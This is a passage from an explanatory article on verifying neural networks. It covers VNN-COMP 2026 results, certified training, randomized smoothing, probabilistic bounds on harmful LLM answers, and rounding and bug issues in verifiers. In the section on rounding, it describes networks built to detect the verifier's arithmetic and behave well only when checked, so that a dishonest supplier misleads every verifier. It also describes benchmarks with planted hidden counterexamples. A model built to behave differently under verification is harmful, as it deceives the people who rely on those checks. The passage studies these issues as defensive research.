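Both of these ReLUs are unstable. At z = 2, the straight-line upper bound on the formula is 2.5 instead of 2, whichever slope the verifier chooses, so the verifier may now have to split cases where it previously had an exact answer. The ReluSplitter benchmark exploits this weakness by destabilising some of the stable units in networks from older benchmarks without changing what the networks compute. α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 of the resulting problems, but tools with weaker branch and bound left between a tenth and a half of them undecided.

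A smaller perturbation set leaves fewer units unstable, so even a large network is often easy to verify if the set is small enough. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether image classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters still recognise an object when the camera moves, and α,β-CROWN decided 99 of its 100 problems. However, typical movements in the benchmark are 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, much smaller than those of a handheld camera.

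### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition, and its main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. The year before, there were eight teams and 16 main-track benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). In 2026, each tool ran on a cloud machine with at most one graphics processor with up to 24 GB of memory. The average time limit per problem ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes, depending on the benchmark.

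α,β-CROWN won, with verdicts on 3,164 problems, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University made it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent that wrote most of the program.

SuperSimple, a baseline tool, attacks the network, then tries CROWN, then CROWN with tuned slopes, and answers "unknown" if none of these settles the question. It never splits a problem into cases, yet it decided 1,551 problems, or 46%. Methods from 2018 to 2021 were therefore enough for nearly half of the competition's problems.

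The results of α,β-CROWN on some of the benchmarks show how little size alone explains:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft networks (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattices | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
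| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The 94% mostly reflects results on small networks. Almost a third of the problems came from the sentence classifiers, each of which has a single hidden layer of 128 units. A refutation also counts as a success for the verifier, even though it shows that the network violates the property being checked. On the traffic sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN decided 80% of the problems, all by refutation, and no other verifier proved a network robust on any image either.

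The choice of problems also affects the overall rate. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, which favours problems that existing tools can at least attempt. Its creators may also filter it, as they did for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers. They removed images that plain CROWN could prove, which made the benchmarks harder, and kept some images with known counterexamples, which are usually easy to find. Neither step is unfair, but a different selection could have substantially raised or lowered the rate.

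### A very large network and two very small ones

VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, has 138 million parameters, far more than the few million that Dolcetti and colleagues gave as the competition's upper end. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. Fifteen proofs took between 9 and 26 seconds each, and the other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds, close to the average limit of 1,200.

The problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues do not report how many pixels each problem alters, or by how much, so we cannot tell how demanding the slow ones were. If only one pixel changes, most of the network's units barely change and stay stable, and the proof takes little more than one set of bounds. The results show that a verifier can handle a network of this size, but not that VGG16 is robust to perturbations anywhere near the 8/255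 that researchers use for CIFAR-10.

The vision transformers have about one two-thousandth as many parameters as VGG16, but they were among the hardest networks in the competition, accounting for 77 of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN left undecided. Their creators had already simplified them a good deal, giving one network two layers and the other three. They had also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is linear once training ends. Both networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The radius was 1/255, an eighth of the usual one.

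They then excluded images that a strong attack could break or that a simple bounding method could prove. This deliberately leaves hard images, so 123 out of 200 understates how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary image. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 images, at about a second each, but because the exclusions removed nearly all known counterexamples, a false proof would probably go unnoticed.

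### Training a network to be provable

Another approach, certified training, makes the network easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on each image, whereas certified training reduces the largest error that the bounds allow. For each image, the training program bounds every class score over the perturbation set. It then calculates the error from the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Most programs use interval bounds because they need little computation.

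The two-ReLU network that we checked by hand shows why this tends to reduce accuracy. Interval bounds put the maximum of f at 4, too high to prove that f stays below 2.5. If training multiplied all the network's weights on x₁ and x₂ by 0.6, the interval bound would drop to 2.4 and the proof would succeed at once. But the true maximum would also drop, from 2 to 1.2, and the output would respond only 60% as strongly to any change in the input. In a real classifier, such training weakens the response to an attacker's changes and to some of the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

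Current methods therefore compromise between provable robustness and accuracy. MTL-IBP trains a network on a weighted sum of two errors, one computed from interval bounds and one from adversarial examples. Giving the interval-bound error more weight makes the network easier to prove robust but usually lowers its accuracy.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks this way for the competition. He gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network, with these results:

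| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

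When the radius increases from 2/255 to 8/255, the ordinary CNN-7's standard accuracy falls by about 26 percentage points and its certified accuracy by 31 points. Even at the smaller radius, it misclassifies one unaltered image in six.

The wide network at 2/255 is more accurate than the narrower one on unaltered images, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. It may be less robust, but α,β-CROWN also timed out on twice as many of its images, and the network may be robust on some or all of those. If we count every timeout as robust, the wide network reaches 74.61% and the narrower one 72.62%. So we can't tell which network is harder to fool, even though both were trained specifically to be verifiable.

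The 2,994 timeouts across the six networks, at 1,000 seconds each, also used about 35 days of computing time without producing a verdict. Kaulen argues that better certified training has limited practical value if verifiers cannot establish the resulting guarantees with reasonable computing resources. He chose 60 problems from these networks for the competition, deliberately including many slow ones. α,β-CROWN decided 38 of them. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but could not prove any image robust.

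### Using two graphics processors

An obvious way to scale up verification is to use many graphics processors at once, as large language models do. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) adapted two methods that large-scale training uses to divide up a network, and tried them with two processors.

In tensor parallelism, each processor holds half of a layer's weights and does half the calculation. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested this on a network with just over a billion parameters, nearly all of them in one very wide layer. Peak memory per processor fell from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. The test shows that a verifier can compute bounds for a network with a billion parameters, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin did not test whether those bounds could prove anything useful.

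This saving makes the bounds looser in deeper networks. To avoid constant communication between the processors, the program uses interval bounds for some hidden units. These are less tight, and the error grows from layer to layer. For a small digit classifier with one pair of divided layers, the bounds matched those from a single processor almost exactly. With two pairs they differed by up to 5.6, and with three pairs by up to 792. The bounds were still valid, but an error of that size would be far larger than any realistic margin.

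The other method divides only the storage. Each processor keeps half of every layer's weights, collects the other half just before using that layer, and discards it afterwards. Since the arithmetic does not change, the bounds are identical to the last digit. On wide networks, the method reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%.

Neither figure is much use for hard problems, which need branch and bound. For these, a verifier has to store a tunable slope for each unstable unit in every case in the batch. For one digit classifier, Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the weights took up about 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB. Dividing that classifier's weights between two processors saved no memory and added about 4 MB of overhead. One of the competition's vision transformers has 0.3 MB of weights, but branch and bound on it needed about 1 GB per processor for 78 cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude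 that future work should divide the slopes instead. Other researchers have tried giving each processor its own share of the cases, which might save time but would not reduce the memory that any single case needs.

### Language models

Nobody in the competition tried to verify a complete language model. The closest benchmark, safeNLP, uses sentences, including questions in which someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. An existing language model turns each sentence and each of its paraphrases into a list of 30 numbers, and the benchmark's creators draw the smallest box that contains all the lists for one sentence. The verifier then checks whether a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, so an untested paraphrase might land outside the box. Even so, α,β-CROWN refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties.

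A full language model would be much harder to verify than the vision transformers. Those cut an image into 4 or 16 patches, and each attention unit compares every patch with every other. With 1,000 words instead of 16 patches, each unit would make about 3,900 times as many comparisons, and a large model has thousands of these units in dozens of layers. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen on bounding methods for large GPT models. Work that combines proofs with an account of a network's internal mechanisms has also produced some results about GPT-2, a language model from 2019. None of this work proves the robustness of a model that people use today.

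### Will proofs catch up?

The best reason for optimism is the progress verifiers have already made. In 2017, Reluplex took days to check a single property across the aircraft networks and could not decide it for some of them. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 of the competition's aircraft problems, taking at most 116 seconds per problem. The competition gives verifiers only one modest graphics processor and a few minutes, but a manufacturer could spend weeks verifying a network it intends to sell. AI agents may also speed up the research, since Vibecheck came within 2% of the winner's total after two months of development.

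Optimists can also answer the theoretical objection that verification is NP-complete. That result concerns the worst case, and certified training shows that engineers can build networks that are easier to verify. They may not need to verify the largest models, because a small verified network could screen a larger system's inputs, as safeNLP's creators suggest. However, a proof about the filter would not show how the larger model treats the inputs that pass.

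Sceptics reply that verifiers have become faster but still cannot handle the networks that most people worry about. A language model with 100 billion parameters is more than a million times the size of the vision transformers in the competition, and the best verifier still fails on more than a third of the problems selected for those transformers. Each additional unstable unit can double the work. If it always did, a thousand times as much computing power would handle only ten more units, so more hardware would not close the gap. In practice, tight bounds prevent most of the doubling, but the bounds become looser as networks get deeper and perturbation sets get larger.

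It is unclear whether certified training can make large networks verifiable, because it makes networks provable partly by making them less sensitive to changes in their inputs. Even with this training, almost two in three CIFAR-10 images have no certificate for perturbations of up to 8/255. Nobody has shown that a language model could remain useful under the same restriction. Some critics go further and say that proof is too strict a standard for large networks.

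Verifiers now finish almost all the competition problems on controllers with a handful of inputs, so the optimists have the better case there. For transformers, the record so far favours the sceptics. The vision transformer benchmark dates from 2023, and its largest network still had only 76,000 parameters in 2026.

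## Can statistical guarantees go where proofs cannot?

The verifiers described so far track a perturbation set through the network layer by layer, and their bounds usually loosen at each nonlinear step. Statistical methods use only the network's outputs. They run the network on many random inputs, count the results, and draw a conclusion that holds with a stated probability. A larger network is no harder to analyse this way, though each run takes longer. Random tests are normally weak evidence that a network can resist an attacker, but randomized smoothing overcomes this weakness by changing the classifier.

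### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. To make each copy, it adds Gaussian noise, changing every number in the image by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for this idea. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest one possible. Suppose the network gives the winning answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then the winner stays the same if someone alters the image by any distance less than

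R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Distance means ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the certified radius is about 1.16.

In the proof, we consider the worst network that fits what we know. Suppose a network classifies 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph as "cat". When an attacker alters the photograph, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the share classified as "cat" falls most if the other 1% lie where the move makes copies more common by the largest factor, which is as far as possible in the direction of the move. The worst network therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with "cat" on the original photograph's side.

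Since 99% of the original cloud lies on the near side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the photograph, a distance of 1.16. Moving the photograph 0.5 towards the boundary lowers the share of "cat" answers to 91%. Moving it by 1 lowers the share to 63%, and at 1.16 the vote is tied. Any other network that answers "cat" on 99% of the original cloud has at least as large a share of "cat" answers after each of these moves.

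The argument needs no assumption about the network, which could be a transformer of any size. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the network might have a flat boundary.

### From a sample to a certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning answer, then count how often that answer appears among 100,000 new copies. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, turns the count into a lower limit on p that has at most a 0.001 probability of being too high. If 99,000 copies give that answer, the limit is about 0.989 and the radius shrinks from 1.16 to just under 1.15. If the limit is one half or lower, the program abstains.

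Only the noise is random here. For any image, including one an attacker picked, the noise sample has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a false radius. If the radius is correct, the guarantee covers every alteration within it, as a proof would.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, we can conclude only that p is at least about 0.99993, because a network with that p would still produce a perfect run about one time in a thousand. The radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ. The limit is 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 4.3σ with a million, so more computing helps little. A larger σ raises the limit but hides more of the picture and makes the network less accurate.

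### How much a radius of 1 covers

An ℓ2 radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one number in an image by its full range of 255 steps, or 100 numbers by 25 steps each. Most of the guarantees in earlier sections cover changes to every number at once. If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image change by ε, the total distance is √3,072 × ε, or about 55ε. A radius of 1 therefore covers a change of only about 4.6/255 to every number. Covering the usual 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74.

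The problem looks worse for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, each image has 150,528 numbers, and a radius of 1 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to 0.66/255 in every number. The smallest step an ordinary image file can record is 1/255, so changing every number by one step would put the image outside the certified range.

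Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images tolerate more noise. Shrinking a 224-pixel image to 56 pixels averages 16 pixels at a time, which cuts the noise to a quarter, so the larger image should remain recognisable at four times the σ, and the radius could also be four times as large. But the distance an attacker covers by changing every number by ε is four times as large too, so the guarantee per number stays the same at best. Researchers rarely set σ above 1, and at σ = 1 the guarantee on ImageNet is at most about 2.5/255 per number, even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label.

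### Results on ImageNet

Ordinary networks classify noisy images badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) instead placed a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of an existing classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) observed that the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately and produces slightly wrong images, so they trained the classifier on noise chosen to make these errors especially harmful. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to handle both denoising and classification in one run.

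The table gives the share of ImageNet images that each method classified correctly and certified at various radii:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Images tested | Noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% | 500 | 100,000 |
| Lei and colleagues (2025) | 64% | 51% | 33% | not given | 500 | 100,000 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% | 100 | 10,000 |

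The progress since 2019 is clear, but the order of the last two rows is less certain. The 64% figure comes from only 100 images, so it could easily be nine points too high or too low. The choice of classifier also affects the results. At radius 1, the 2022 denoising method certifies 54% of images in the comparison by Hedayatnia and colleagues but 41% in the one by Lei and colleagues.

No verifier that uses bound propagation has come close to these results on ImageNet. The closest deterministic method uses a network designed so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. A large enough margin then proves robustness in a single run, without sampling. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales this design to two billion parameters. The network classifies 41% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly and is provably robust at radius 1 on 22.4%. Proofs can therefore reach very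 large networks designed for them, but smoothing currently certifies more than twice as many images.

Smoothing is slow, though. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 test images would take over 1,500 hours, according to *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026). Lei and colleagues timed recent methods at 6 seconds to 52 minutes per image, and their own was the fastest.

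Voting without computing a radius takes far less time. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies, but the program abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also force it to abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie while staying within the certified radius.

### Faster certificates with weaker guarantees

Two papers from 2026 try to avoid most of the sampling. In one, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues run the network once, replace most of it with a linear approximation near the image, and calculate how noise would spread the scores. They then sample from that calculated spread, which requires no further runs. On small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, this was up to 494 times faster.

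However, the confidence limit now describes samples from the approximation, and more samples cannot correct an error in the approximation. A linear approximation works best for small changes, and this noise is large. With σ = 0.5, the noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about 28, while the certified radii are around 1. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that their certificates remain valid, but their method, unlike ordinary smoothing, depends on how nonlinear the network is.

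Park and colleagues train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict in one run what share of noisy copies would agree. Some of its predictions are too high, so they measure its errors on a separate set of, say, 999 images. If we rank these errors together with the error for a new image from the same source, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so there is at most a 1% chance that it exceeds the 990th smallest of the 999. If the 990th smallest error is 0.05 and the surrogate predicts 0.99 for the new image, we can use 0.94 instead, which gives a radius of 0.78 at σ = 0.5. This ranking argument is called conformal prediction. Certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing, with one run instead of up to 10,000.

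Both the image and the noise are now random. About 1% of radii, plus a small allowance for sampling error, may be too large, and those could belong to exactly the images an attacker would pick. The guarantee does not apply to an image that someone has already altered, because that image does not come from the same source. The radius also applies to the smoothed classifier, while the user receives the surrogate's answer. Whenever the radius is positive, the two agree on the original image with the stated probability. But the surrogate is an ordinary network, and its answer may still change when someone alters the image.

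### Conformal verifiers

Two tools in the 2026 verification competition, NNV and n2v, use conformal prediction for verification. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV's version scales better to larger networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. In its simplest form, such a method draws 999 random inputs from the perturbation set and records the margin on each. The chance that one more random input has a lower margin than all of these is at most one in a thousand. Because this probability is over the random choice of input, the guarantee covers most of the set but not its worst point. A third tool, SobolBox, reports a property as proved if sampling and a search for extreme outputs find no violation. Its developer describes these results as unsound.

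The weighted sum used earlier to explain adversarial examples also shows why smoothing can protect against an attacker when conformal verification cannot. Suppose the sum is a classifier's margin, all 3,072 weights have size m, and the margin on some image is 10m. An attacker can reduce the margin by 96m by shifting every input value by 8/255 in the worst direction, but random shifts within the same limits mostly cancel out. Only about one in 10²³ random perturbations of the image would change the classifier's answer, so no feasible sample would reveal the vulnerability.

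Smoothing does reveal it. Noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves the margin by about 28m, so more than a third of the noisy copies get the other answer. The certified radius is then at most 0.18, much less than the attack's distance of 1.74. Smoothing can turn random samples into a guarantee against the worst case because its noise is much larger than the alterations it protects against.

For large image classifiers, this is a good trade if the likely attacks are small in total distance and there is time to run the network thousands of times. The loss of accuracy can be modest. Lei and colleagues started with a classifier that was 81% accurate, and it still classified 76% of unaltered images correctly after they added a diffusion model and smoothing. But the deployed system has to use the vote over many runs instead of the original network's single answer.

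Statistical guarantees lose this advantage on small images. On CIFAR-10, Lei and colleagues certified 61.4% of images at radius 0.5, which covers changes of up to 2.3/255 to every number in the image. At 2/255, α,β-CROWN certified 66% of images for the best network Kaulen trained for the competition, and those certificates are proofs about the network itself.

### The chance of a harmful answer

Smoothing is harder to apply to a chatbot because it relies on a vote among matching answers, and free text rarely repeats word for word. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) note that smoothing works mainly for classification and cannot help much if the original model does badly on altered inputs. They instead limit how far a model's scores are likely to move when a prompt changes at random, for example through typing errors or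 different formatting. They tested this on models with seven or eight billion parameters, on tasks where the first word or symbol of the output gives the answer. Their certificates hold with a stated probability over random changes, so a deliberately chosen wording could move the scores further.

A language model's answer to a given prompt is usually random. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program running it draws one according to those probabilities. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives upper and lower limits on the probability that the answer to a given prompt is harmful.

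The upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer comes from sampling answers and applying the Clopper–Pearson bound. In one experiment with Microsoft's Phi-4, none of the sampled answers was harmful, but the upper limit was 26% at 95% confidence. The researchers had allowed only 1,000 tokens in total, and a limit of 26% corresponds to a sample of about a dozen harmless answers. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take nearly four million harmless answers in a row.

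The lower limit involves no statistical uncertainty. If a harmful answer consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.02 and 0.5, the model produces it with probability 0.001. Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible answers and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. They count an answer as harmful as soon as harmful text appears, whatever follows, so they can stop exploring that branch. They choose where to search using a pattern in the model's internal values that tends to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. If the pattern were a poor guide, the search would find fewer harmful answers and the limit would be smaller, but it would still be valid.

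For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, the statistical bounds on the probability of a harmful answer were about 6 in ten million and 4.9%, a difference of more than 80,000 times. Both bounds depend on what counts as harmful. In three of the experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. That test would wrongly flag a refusal that mentioned one of the terms and miss dangerous advice that used none of them.

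Showing that a model is safe requires the upper limit, which still comes from ordinary sampling. The exact lower limit can only show that a model is unsafe. Some researchers hope to estimate such small probabilities without sampling. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend their method from single prompts to random selections of prompts. The results would better represent typical users, but they would still give no guarantee against someone who searches for the worst prompt.

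## What does a robustness proof leave out?

A robustness proof shows that a network's answer stays the same throughout one perturbation set. Someone who relies on the network also needs the set to contain the right images, the result to extend to unseen inputs, the verifier to be free of bugs, and the machine around the network to act safely on its answers. Researchers have made much more progress on some of these problems than on others.

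### Which images should count as the same?

The usual perturbation set lets every pixel value change by up to ε. It approximates the set of images that a person would read the same way as the original, but it can include images that people would read differently or omit some that they would read the same way.

Some handwritten digits are ambiguous. A carelessly written 1 may look like a 7, and a network that switches from 1 to 7 after a slight alteration has arguably made no mistake. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. They ran α,β-CROWN on three digit classifiers and three CIFAR-10 classifiers and collected more than 5,000 counterexamples. These were too many for a human expert to judge, so they had other classifiers vote on the labels. A label counted as reasonable if at least 3 of 9 classifiers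 chose it for a digit, or 4 of 13 for a photograph. A counterexample was a false alarm if the network's new label was reasonable for the altered image.

Their counts add up to 190 false alarms among 3,320 digits (5.7%) and 75 among 2,231 photographs (3.4%). They then checked the results for one network of each type by eye and found many false alarms that the vote had missed. On the digit network, the vote flagged 48 of 695 counterexamples, while the manual check found 79 (11.4%). On the photograph network, the vote flagged 12 of 615, while the manual check found 35 (5.7%). So the standard definition is somewhat too strict, but roughly nine in ten of the counterexamples checked by eye were real errors.

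Afzal and colleagues also tried a looser property, which lets the network give any label that is reasonable for the original image according to the vote. On the same digit network, false alarms fell to 3.2% of counterexamples, and the number of images proved robust rose from 294 to 307. But if several of the voting classifiers make the same mistake, the looser property can allow the network to make it too.

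The usual set also leaves out many harmless changes. Slightly brighter light might raise every value in a photograph by 20 steps, well outside a radius of 8/255. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by the full 255 steps. A larger ε does not solve this, because a radius of 128/255 is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey.

Verification researchers reply that we can describe the alteration itself. Suppose t is the strength of a blur, and the altered image is (1 − t) times the original plus t times a fully blurred copy. Both pictures are fixed, so every pixel is a linear function of t. A small linear layer placed in front of the network can therefore compute the altered image from t. The verifier then has to consider only one input, t, instead of 3,072.

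*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Duong, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriS, a tool that builds such additions for filters and other alterations that change many values in a coordinated way. Existing verifiers can then handle the combined network. On 5,508 problems involving images, audio and healthcare data, VeriS verified 78% of the specifications.

Other alterations have no simple formula. For one benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, researchers trained a generative network to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits and connected it to a classifier. Six tools solved all 72 problems, according to Ladner and colleagues. Those proofs cover only the images the generative network can produce, which may not include every slant found in people's handwriting. Someone also has to think of each type of alteration in advance, since a proof against blur,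 for example, does not cover snow on a road sign.

### Inputs that nobody has checked

Certified accuracy on a test set is evidence about future inputs. If a verifier proves robustness on 66% of 10,000 test images, and future images come from the same source, it should succeed on about 66% of those too, probably within one percentage point. But we don't know which images those will be, and the estimate may be wrong if the camera or the weather changes.

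One solution is to run the verifier on each new input as it arrives. This works even if an attacker has already altered the input by up to ε. The original is then within ε of the altered input, so if the network gives the same answer everywhere within that distance, it gives that answer to the original too. However, a proof that takes several minutes is too slow for a moving car.

A proof of global robustness would cover all inputs at once. No useful network can satisfy the obvious definition, which requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same answer. Any network that gives two different answers has a boundary between them, and inputs on opposite sides of it can be as close together as we like. Researchers therefore take account of confidence, the weight between 0 and 1 that softmax gives to the winning class.

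Athavale and colleagues compare two definitions of robustness that depend on the network's confidence. The older, asymmetric definition says that if the network gives an answer with high confidence, no small change to the input may change that answer. Their own, symmetric definition requires two nearby inputs to get the same answer only if the network is confident about both.

In a network with two classes and a confidence threshold of 0.9, confidence reaches the threshold when one score exceeds the other by about 2.2. The asymmetric definition holds if no allowed alteration can shift the difference between the scores by 2.2. The symmetric one holds if none can shift it by 4.4, from 2.2 in favour of one class to 2.2 in favour of the other. Under the symmetric definition, an attacker could still turn a confident "stop" into a hesitant "go", so this definition makes sense only if the system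 treats hesitant answers differently, for instance by referring them to a person.

Proving either property is much harder than proving local robustness, because the verifier has to check every pair of nearby inputs. If k units are unstable, each input can fall in any of up to 2^k linear pieces of the network, so a pair can fall in up to 2^(2k) combinations of pieces. Many more units are also unstable over the whole input space than around a single input.

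According to Athavale and colleagues, the previous best method handled networks with 15 ReLUs. Their tool, TwoSafe, handles networks with one layer of 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. They tested it on networks already in use, including one that classifies particles at CERN and one on wearable devices that recognises human activity. Local verifiers can still handle larger networks than TwoSafe can, with thousands of units. Even a globally robust network can be confidently wrong about a whole class of inputs.

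### Rounding

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers usually store a network's values in 32 bits and round after each operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), a function used in some networks. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.0000029 gives about 0.9374999. Adding 1 to the larger input should give about 16.0000029, but the computer cannot store that number in 32 bits, so it rounds up to about 16.0000038, and the division gives too small a result.

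The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors, or different versions of the same software, may add numbers in different orders.

Researchers have known for some time that floating-point error can invalidate proofs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented an efficient way to find such failures in two verifiers. Some tools, including PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, now allow for rounding in their own calculations.

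Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this precaution is not enough. It gives correct bounds on what the network would compute in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network may compute something else. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in response, and these misled every verifier they tested. For example, a dishonest supplier could hide the sum above inside a network and multiply its result by a huge weight, so that the network behaves well on the verifier's computer and badly on the customer's.

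For an honestly trained network, requiring every margin to exceed a small positive number instead of zero would prevent most rounding problems, because it leaves room for ordinary errors.

A more thorough approach is to verify the program that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 programs whose correct verdicts were already known. The programs ranged from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools were right on 11% of the programs and wrong on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. About one in five of the verdicts they reached was wrong. These tools take rounding into account, but at present they are a poor substitute for specialised verifiers.

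### Bugs in the verifier

A false proof is harder to expose than a false counterexample, because the input that would refute it may be well hidden.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks with hidden counterexamples. The networks were trained to give wrong answers on certain chosen inputs and correct, robust answers on most others, so that ordinary attacks would fail. The 206 planted counterexamples revealed real bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every property in the 2025 competition's version was false, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. The 2026 version seems to include some true properties, since five tools each proved 14 of its 60.

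Ladner and colleagues also count incorrect results across the main track of the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN gave one, on SoundnessBench. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94, with 86 on the sentence classifiers and eight on SoundnessBench. If it had returned "unknown" on those 94 problems, it would have finished third.

These figures combine wrong verdicts with cases in which a tool reported a violation but supplied no valid counterexample, so they don't show how many false proofs NeuralSAT produced. For example, the tool Agate had 955 such results, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that processed its counterexamples.

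A low count of incorrect results is also weak evidence that a tool is sound. SobolBox had only two, although its developer calls its proofs unsound. When tools disagree, the organisers treat a proof as false only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample, so a false proof that nobody refutes earns full points.

The organisers changed the rules for counterexamples in 2026. In earlier years, they accepted inputs slightly outside the perturbation set to allow for rounding, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another earned points for a "counterexample" to it. Now the input must lie exactly within the set, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property, they penalise any tool that claimed to have proved it. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample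 still earns its points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that claimed a proof.

### Proofs that another program can check

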